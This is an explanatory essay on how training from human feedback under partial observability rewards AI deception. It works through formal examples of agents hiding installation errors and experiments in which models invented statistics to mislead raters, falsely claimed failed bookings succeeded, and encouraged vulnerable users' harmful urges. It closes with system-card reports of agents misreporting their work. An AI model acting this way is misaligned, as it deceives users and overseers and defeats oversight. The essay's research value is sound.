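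The agent first installs Nvidia's drivers, which let the computer use its graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The drivers always install correctly, but CUDA installs with probability p. The drivers are worth 1 point to the evaluator, CUDA is worth 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The evaluator may also dislike hidden failures, so a failure without an error message is worth r points less.

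### The return as it looks from the log

A state sequence, written s, is a complete course of events, such as installing the drivers, failing to install CUDA with the errors discarded, and stopping. Its true return G(s) is the sum of the points for its states. The evaluator doesn't see s, only the log O(s) that it produces. The evaluator's belief is written B(s | o), the probability they give to s after reading a log o. The return as it looks to them is the belief-weighted average:

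G_obs(s) = the sum, over all sequences s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

A policy π can produce different sequences, because CUDA sometimes installs and sometimes fails. J(π) is the average of G over these sequences, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over them. The evaluator wants J to be high. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's comparisons of logs as comparisons of the sequences themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers G_obs up to a constant, and then trains the agent to maximise J_obs.

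The important log contains a success message for the drivers and nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error message. The evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the second case. If p_hide is 0.5 and the extra penalty r is 1, the evaluator values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
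|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| It tries CUDA openly and fails | An error | −4 | −4 |
| It tries CUDA with errors discarded and fails | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| It tries CUDA either way and succeeds | A success message | 11 | 11 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that tries openly has a true and apparent average of 3.5. An agent that discards errors has a true average of 3, because it loses the extra point with each failure. But its failures look like −2 instead of −4, so its apparent average is 4.5. Training therefore produces the agent that discards its errors.

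### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

The two agents that try CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so the chance of success does not affect which of them looks better. An open failure looks worth −4. A silent log looks worth

1 − p_hide × (5 + r),

since a hidden failure is worth 5 + r points less than stopping after the drivers. Hiding pays whenever this is more than −4, which means whenever

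p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. An evaluator who is 80 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure still values it at −3.8, slightly more than a log that shows the failure. Hiding the failure therefore benefits the agent, because the evaluator still sees a 20 per cent chance that the agent left CUDA alone, which would be a much better outcome.

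The more the evaluator minds hiding, the less suspicion is needed to deter it. The threshold falls to 50 per cent when r is 5 and to 20 per cent when r is 20. When r is 0, the agent benefits from hiding its failures at any level of suspicion short of certainty, but the evaluator then does not care whether the agent hides them.

Lang and colleagues tested this formula by training agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, holding p at 0.5 and varying r and p_hide. The agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts.

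### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error E⁺(s) is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), and the underestimation error E⁻(s) is the amount by which G(s) exceeds G_obs(s). Each is 0 when there is no such excess. In the table, the evaluator's estimate is 3 points too high for a hidden failure and 3 points too low for an agent that stops. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the sequences that a policy π produces.

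Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref. They choose a π_ref with the highest possible true return.

- π exhibits deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- π exhibits overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

A policy deceptively inflates if, compared with the reference policy, it makes the evaluator overestimate more and also looks better. The agent that discards errors meets both conditions because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition formalizes Park and colleagues' definition of deception.

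A policy overjustifies if it reduces the evaluator's underestimate but achieves less. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour going through the past week in detail, the adviser is better informed but the project suffers.

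Their main result, Theorem 4.5, connects the two definitions. It assumes deterministic observations, meaning each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* has the highest true return but does not look best, and a policy π_obs looks best but does not have the highest true return, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every sequence,

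E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s),

because one of the two errors is always 0 and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Replacing π* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up by the same amount, so the average overestimate must rise or the average underestimate must fall. If the overestimate rises, π_obs meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If the underestimate falls, π_obs meets both conditions for overjustification, since it also achieves less.

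Deterministic observations matter only for the claim that ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The rest of the argument applies to any process that chooses what looks best. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, suggests something similar in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, but says he would want to check the mathematics.

The theorem needs the condition that π* does not look best, though the paper's appendix leaves it out when restating the theorem. Suppose the evaluators of the robot hand had been certain that a hand covering the ball was holding it. A hand that always grasped the ball and a hand that only hovered would then have looked equally good, and training might have produced either one. The hovering hand would have fooled its evaluators, but it would not count as deceptive inflation, because it would not look better than the reference.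 Nor would it count as overjustification, because nobody would have underestimated the grasping hand.

Whether a robot counts as deceptive also depends on the reference policy it is compared with. Emmons explains this to Filan with a telephone book. A robot that stands still leaves its owner ignorant of the names on page 79, whereas a robot that read the book aloud would not, but it would be odd to call the first robot deceptive for that. Comparing it with a robot that does the owner's task as well as possible avoids the problem, since the comparison then concerns only what the owner cares about. Filan points out a remaining oddity. If the best possible policy happens to teach people a great deal, a policy that teaches them less could count as deceptive. Emmons replies that one could use a more modest reference, but the theorem would then probably no longer hold. He and his co-authors considered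 letting readers choose any reference, but decided that it would be too easy to choose a misleading one.

### When the best decision is to stop

Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if the probability of success, p, is above 1/3, because the expected gain, 10p − 5(1 − p), is otherwise zero or negative. If p is below 1/3, the agent should install the drivers and stop.

Ordinary RLHF never produces an agent that stops without trying CUDA, as long as the CUDA installation has any chance of success. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log. An agent that tries CUDA and discards the error messages leaves the same log when the installation fails, and a success message when it works. The second agent therefore looks better to the evaluator on average, however the evaluator rates a silent log.

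Suppose p is 0.1, p_hide is 0.9 and r is 1. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because they strongly suspect a hidden failure. They value hiding errors at −2.86 and correctly value trying openly at −2.5, so training selects open installation. The agent fails nine times out of ten and reports each failure accurately. There is no deceptive inflation, but there is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points by not stopping, in order to avoid a log that looks suspicious.

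Filan suggests that overjustification is a downside of worrying about deception, and Emmons agrees that it can be seen that way. Filan also compares it to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to prove something about themselves. Emmons notes that a person who signals bears the loss themselves, whereas an overjustifying agent gets a better rating and the evaluator bears the loss. He also sees a more hopeful side, since the same training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for showing what it does well.

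### A log that nobody wanted

In Lang and colleagues' second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints a message only if it fails. The agent can add a --verbose flag, which produces a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to see. In addition to the value of installing Python, a NumPy success without the log is worth 5 points, a success with the log is worth 5 − r, and a failure is worth −1.

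Here a silent log can mean either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent stopped after installing Python. The evaluator assigns probability p_default to the quiet success. Even when a quiet installation is truly best, ordinary RLHF does not choose it, because stopping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of an error message.

Training chooses between stopping and the long log. Stopping looks worth 5 × p_default, and the long log looks worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p). The two are equal when

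p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The agent doesn't install NumPy but takes credit for installing it if the evaluator's trust in the agent is above 0.3, and prints the long log if that trust is lower. In the experiments, the agents mostly switched where the formula predicts, but in four cases they printed the long log where it predicts they would have stopped.

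The first of these outcomes shows that overjustification is a broader category than its name suggests. If the evaluator's trust is 0.9, stopping appears to be worth 4.5 points but is worth nothing beyond Python, so it is deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, even though the agent has not justified anything. A quiet installation is actually worth 2 points on average, and the evaluator underestimates it by an average of 0.25. Stopping removes this underestimate but gives up the 2 points, so it meets both conditions for overjustification.

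### Training that allows for what the evaluator sees

In all these cases, the training method assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting this assumption. They gave the reward model the evaluator's exact beliefs and fitted its state rewards to the evaluator's choices between logs. For each example, they used all 28 possible pairs of state sequences and the exact probabilities of a simulated evaluator's choices between them. They repeated each training run ten times and got the same policy each time. The penalty r was always 1.

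| Setting | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Try openly | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | Tries openly | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Install quietly | Stops after Python | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Install quietly | Prints the long log | Installs quietly |

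Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. The correction gives the evaluator no new information. In the second setting, the evaluator still underestimates the agent by 5.4 points when it stops, but the training method no longer treats that low rating as accurate.

The correction failed in the first setting because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the command would have discarded errors. The choices determine only the average value of an open success and a success with errors discarded, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, values of 9 for the open success and 11 for the other would produce exactly the same choices as the true value of 10 for each. With those values, the agent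 that discards errors averages 3.5 and the agent that tries openly averages 3, which reverses their true order. Larger shifts in the same direction fit the choices equally well.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and their Theorem 5.2 says exactly how large it is. Even with unlimited comparisons and complete knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, a return function fits the choices if and only if it has the form

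G + G′ + a constant,

where G′ is itself a sum of points for states, and its average under the evaluator's belief is 0 for every possible log. If the only such G′ is 0, the choices determine the true return up to the constant. Otherwise, no amount of extra data of the same kind will help.

In the NumPy example, the only such G′ is 0. Several sequences of events each produce a unique log, and these logs are enough to work out the value of stopping after Python. The value Python adds is the difference between installing Python and then failing at NumPy, and failing at NumPy straight away. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of stopping after Python. The value of a quiet success then follows from the silent log. If p_default is 0.1, the evaluator values the silent log at only 0.5 points more than stopping after Python. The evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of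 only a tenth, and that possibility accounts for the whole half point, so a quiet success must be worth 5.

Emmons gives Filan a more general explanation. When evaluators are unsure which outcome occurred, their ratings combine the values of several possible outcomes. A training method can separate those values if the combinations vary. But if the ratio between the probabilities an evaluator assigns to two outcomes never changes, the method cannot tell their values apart.

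The second setting in the table has the same ambiguity as the first, yet the corrected training found the best policy there. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, so the method has a theoretical guarantee in only two of its three successes. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

Applying the correction outside such small examples would be difficult, because somebody would have to specify what the evaluator believes after every possible observation. People's beliefs differ, and in a complex environment nobody has a belief about every detail of the state. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features they care about. They prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the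 inferred return. They also suggest combining many ratings based on partial observations with a few based on full observations, which are harder to collect. Another of their suggestions is to let evaluators question the agent about what they cannot see, which would require something like the vault's direct translator.

A later paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), also analyzes mistaken beliefs, tracing mathematically how errors in a model of the environment distort beliefs about the state and how those beliefs distort the learned reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and that when the state is uncertain, the reward is the average over the possible states.

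### The simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues used a formula in place of human raters in their experiments. It computes the expected return of each log, and the better-looking log is more likely to be chosen as the difference between the two grows. They say this is unrealistic but optimistic, since real raters are likely to cause problems at least as bad.

They also give an example in which a different way of choosing would not help, because no pattern of ratings leads to the best option. An agent has three options. The best one usually produces the same observation as a worse one, but it occasionally ends in the third option's outcome, which looks different. If the evaluator prefers the shared observation, training picks the worse option, because it produces that observation every time. If the evaluator prefers the other observation, training picks the third option.

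A more important limitation is that the evaluator does not know which policy produced the logs. Someone who knew that an agent always tried CUDA and discarded its errors would realise that every silent log hid a failure, value each one at −5 instead of −2, and arrive at the agent's true average of 3. As with the robot hand, an ideal reasoner who knew the policy would not be misled on average, even without seeing the logs.

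An evaluator can have accurate beliefs about agents in general and still train one that hides its failures. Suppose that early in training half of all silent logs come from agents that sensibly stopped, so an evaluator with a p_hide of 0.5 is right. That evaluator's ratings train an agent that always tries CUDA and hides its failures, after which every silent log conceals a failure. If the evaluator notices and raises p_hide above 83 per cent, the agent no longer benefits from hiding. Filan describes this as an equilibrium problem, since the evaluator's beliefs affect which policy training produces, and the policy determines which beliefs are accurate. Emmons says that he and his co-authors thought about evaluators who choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour, but the paper does not analyse how training would reach such an equilibrium.

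Because observations depend only on the state, the model also leaves out agents that describe their own results, such as an investment manager that falsely tells a client their savings are growing.

The model also leaves out the human evaluator's lack of time or skill, although Emmons tells Filan this was part of the motivation. If a chess program examines ten times as many positions as its opponent, it has in a sense seen things the opponent has not, even though both are looking at the same board.

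### How raters' beliefs change their ratings

In Lang and colleagues' installation example, the evaluator's suspicion about what has already happened determines what the agent learns to do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether real people's ratings are affected by a related belief about what the agent is capable of. A rater watching a car drive along the edge of a cliff may prefer that route to a longer, safer one if they expect the car to drive perfectly, but not if they expect it to make mistakes.

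The researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other slower, more cautious driving.

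After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 participants in each. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

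Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can produce different ratings, but not that either video alone changes them. The researchers also excluded more than 40 per cent of the people they recruited, so the result may not apply to less attentive raters.

To test how much such beliefs affect training, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid with two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters compared its paths while assuming a certain rate of random moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, training with raters who knew this gave an average return of −7.36. Training with raters who assumed it made no random moves gave −8.45, because their agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four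 error rates, but at 10 per cent, raters who wrongly assumed no random moves did better, with 3.11 against 1.47. The researchers recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them its latest behaviour while they rate.

Dandekar and colleagues attribute the result of their driving study to participants' beliefs about the car. Participants' written comments support this, since those who had seen the crashes described the car as less safe. But the crash video may also have made accidents more vivid and caution more attractive in general, which would be a change in what people value. The ratings alone are consistent with both explanations.

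The second explanation is impossible in Lang and colleagues' model, which has one evaluator whose reward function never changes and whose mood never affects a rating. Hiding an error message can change what the evaluator believes about the installation, but not how many points a working copy of CUDA is worth to them. Every failure in the model therefore comes from what the log leaves out or how the evaluator interprets it.

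## Answers and code that mislead raters short of time

The evaluator in the installation example has unlimited time to read a log of a few lines. People who rate language models often have only minutes to judge a text that would take much longer to check. Two groups of researchers trained language models on feedback with similar weaknesses and examined what the models learned. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers and computer programs under a time limit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used feedback from simulated users, some of whom lacked a fact they needed, while others were emotionally vulnerable.

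### Three minutes for an answer

Both tasks in the first experiment have known correct results. In one, a language model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. Several people without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the other, the model writes a program to solve a problem, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

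Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers about the passages. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage beside it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who cheated, worked carelessly or agreed blindly with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

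The training reward came from reward models and tests rather than from these raters. For the passages, the researchers used one of two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two language models. No large set of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers watched how people checked them and found that they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the raters themselves.

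Real accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose and the raters' verdicts got worse.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, earlier judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Answers, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
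| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an improvement in the model cannot explain the change. In the first setting, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

The raters stayed careful when judging the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on answers from either version of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of individual raters in the three settings, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for the programs, where there were only ten raters and the p-value was 0.049.

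Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which is possible when the right answers are known. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the models to mislead raters.

### Invented statistics and tangled code

The raters had to explain their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues used these explanations to work out how the trained models had misled the raters. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong option with invented statistics about economic gains in Britain and Australia. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as the reason. In other answers, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that happened to favour the wrong option.

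Both tactics control the rater's evidence. The rater's reasoning was sound, because such statistics would have supported the answer if they had been real. The real fragments are harder to catch, because a rater who looks one up will find it in the passage and must read the rest to see that it misleads. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Unlike the owner of the diamond vault, these raters could have found the truth in the material they were given, but they didn't have enough time.

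The model already invented evidence before RLHF, so this may have begun as the ordinary tendency of language models to make things up. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and RLHF made them more convincing.

Other tactics exploited the raters' limits without hiding anything from them. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed that its argument was flawed. After training, its arguments were consistent and their causal mistakes were subtler. An argument with such a mistake still contained everything a rater needed to spot it, so accepting the argument is evaluator error.

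The programs are harder to classify. After training, the incorrect ones had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make a program easier to follow. Raters who could not follow the code relied on tests instead. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, against 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. Yet it passed every test the rater wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first one. The complete code was on the screen and the test results were accurate, so the rater's mistake was to trust a few easy tests. But code that nobody can read in ten minutes also hides what reading it would have revealed, so this case is as borderline as the robot hand.

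None of these tactics is manipulation in the narrow sense, because the raters still wanted to find the right answer and earned more when they did.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly separated flawed from sound programs written by a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on programs from models trained with ordinary RLHF. One possible explanation is that these models had no plan to mislead that the probe could detect, just as the robot hand needed no such plan to hover.

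### The missing passage

The most serious objection came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had meant to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they used the published code to rerun the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the reward model scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

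The model in training also saw little of the passage, because the code cut it off after the first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86 to 89 per cent of cases they did not. In the reruns, the trained model chose the same letter (either A or B) about 98 per cent of the time and then argued for it.

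Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, which is chance level with two options.

Because they changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the newer model and instructions but without the full passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, which was their definition of reward hacking. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The definition is rather strict, though, because it excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and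 colleagues reported.

The reanalysis did not repeat the human study and tested only one of the three settings by experiment. For the programs, the critics found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

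Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They add that popular training software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system built with a fault so that researchers can study it, and maintain that the deception was unintended.

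This reply fits poorly with the 2024 paper, which presents its training as standard practice and contrasts it with studies that used rewards designed to fail. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, even though that model saw part of it, so readers could hardly have learned the design from the table.

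The passage experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but better evidence about the effects of partial observability. The reward model could not see the passage and favoured arguments that only sounded right. The language model learned to produce such arguments, which also convinced people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues corrected, the model became more accurate once both it and its judge could see the passage.

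### A failed booking and a craving

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from a chatbot's users, such as a thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and to avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

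In one set of conversations, a user wants to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give low ratings to replies that mention it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had not tried to book, or cast doubt on the plan with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

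The false claim works by controlling the user's evidence. The user still wants the ticket and is right to be pleased with a successful booking, but the chatbot's own message is the only evidence that the booking succeeded. The claim has the same effect as the deceptive inflation in the installation log, except that here the system being judged writes the evidence itself.

In the therapy conversations, users describe a strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and they reward replies that support it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was reasonable, and that it was proud of her. She rewarded the reply because it made her feel approved of. Seeing more of the state would not have corrected her rating, because she already knew the facts of her own situation.

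A third set of conversations comes closest to manipulation in the narrow sense. The user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. The simulation then determines whether the user tries it. Users who try it have a good experience at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to make the harmful choice more likely, partly by leaving out the risks. It thus influenced what users did partly by controlling what they knew.

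Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve the stronger term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people's preferences. Their simulated users already had their cravings when the conversations began, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find users' weak spots during training, but it could not show whether months of such conversations would change what people value.

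The same training signal produced both kinds of behaviour, and one sometimes led to the other. A chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also consistently lied about bookings.

### One vulnerable user in fifty

A hidden error message misleads every user equally, since none of them can see it. But encouraging a gambler earns a good rating only from some people, and many would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The vulnerable users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, who came across as independent, did not.

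Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns the most reward because both groups get replies they rate highly.

The chatbot could learn which users were gullible without being told. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and independent users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat users who liked red as vulnerable and those who liked blue as independent. In another follow-up, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. There, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with independent users.

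Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The false bookings harm more people but are easier to discover, because a traveller will eventually arrive at a hotel that has no reservation. The gambler gets no such evidence of harm and may remain grateful for the encouragement.

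### Simulated users and small models

One objection is that no real person gave feedback in this experiment. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority of people, because 2 per cent was enough. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but the reanalysis has since weakened that support. Carroll, who co-led the experiment with simulated users, also co-wrote the reanalysis. He and his co-authors still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems.

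The situations are also artificial, since the booking tool always fails and harmful choices lead to better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

The models were also small. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Williams and colleagues repeated their own experiment on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion, and harmful behaviour increased there too. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, but neither study tested a model nearly as capable as the best systems of 2026.

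Training continued until ratings stopped rising, so one could also object that it optimised for them unusually hard. Williams and colleagues answer that their method is a weak optimiser because it finds new behaviour only by random variation. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, and they expect stronger methods to make it more effective.

Results may differ when a company balances ratings against other goals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes such training, with a reward based on which messages had received a "Love Reaction" from users. The model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent when the user signal had a moderate weight and to 2.8 per cent when it had a high one. Adjusting the weights kept the problem small. Overusing goodbyes is much milder than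 encouraging theft, but it is also easy to count, whereas harmful advice to one user in fifty would barely affect an average.

### Filters and later results

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

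They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. The filter could see the tool's error messages, which users could not, and its instructions gave hiding them from the user as an example of deception. With this filter, the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it unexpectedly learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often failed to recognise this subtler pressure on what users wanted.

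Later studies have found more cases of training for approval at the expense of truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares two Llama models before and after RLHF and reports that they became more indifferent to whether their statements were true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, and a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing.

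Sycophancy has also appeared in a commercial product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, validated a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. As in the therapy conversations, the model flattered the user but had no fact to conceal.

Researchers have since tried more specific remedies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards aimed directly at deception and signals a model produces by monitoring itself. It also distinguishes deception from hallucination when tracing the source of a fabricated claim, a distinction that would help explain the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

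*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives some reason for caution about generalizing any of these results. It tested existing frontier models without training them on feedback. Rates of manipulation varied widely between scenarios, and the highest rates occurred only when instructions explicitly permitted it, which deployed systems do not typically have. A model's rank on one task did not carry over to others. A developer who finds that a chatbot never encourages gamblers still has to check whether it admits that a booking failed.

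## What AI agents report about their own work

The booking chatbot had only one failed action to report. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks, may take hundreds of actions before it reports back. A record of these actions usually exists, but reading it could take up the time that the agent was supposed to save. The person who set the task therefore often judges the work from the closing summary, so the evaluator's main observation is text that the agent wrote.

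The agent in the installation example could hide a failure. An agent that writes its own summary can also claim that a test passed when it never ran the test. Developers look for such claims before they release a model, and they publish some of what they find in a system card, a document about the model's tests and known faults.

### Claims about work that never happened

In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes a case from its staff's everyday use of the model. The model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, "even though it knew it had not". When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script simply assigned the known answer and that the integral it had cited never produced that result. The judgment about what the model knew comes from an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes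 before it acts or answers. OpenAI also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, and says the absolute rates were low.

Anthropic has found similar behaviour in its Claude models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong review of the system card that Anthropic published in May 2026, lists several failures. The model falsely reported that it was looking after pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), and it fabricated a check of which model a transcript belonged to. For Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, Anthropic drew on 886 real sessions of internal use and found six recurring patterns of failure, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026). For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

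GPT-5.1, also a released model, used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The answer may well be correct, but its stated origin is false, and a reader might trust a figure more if it seems to come from a source.

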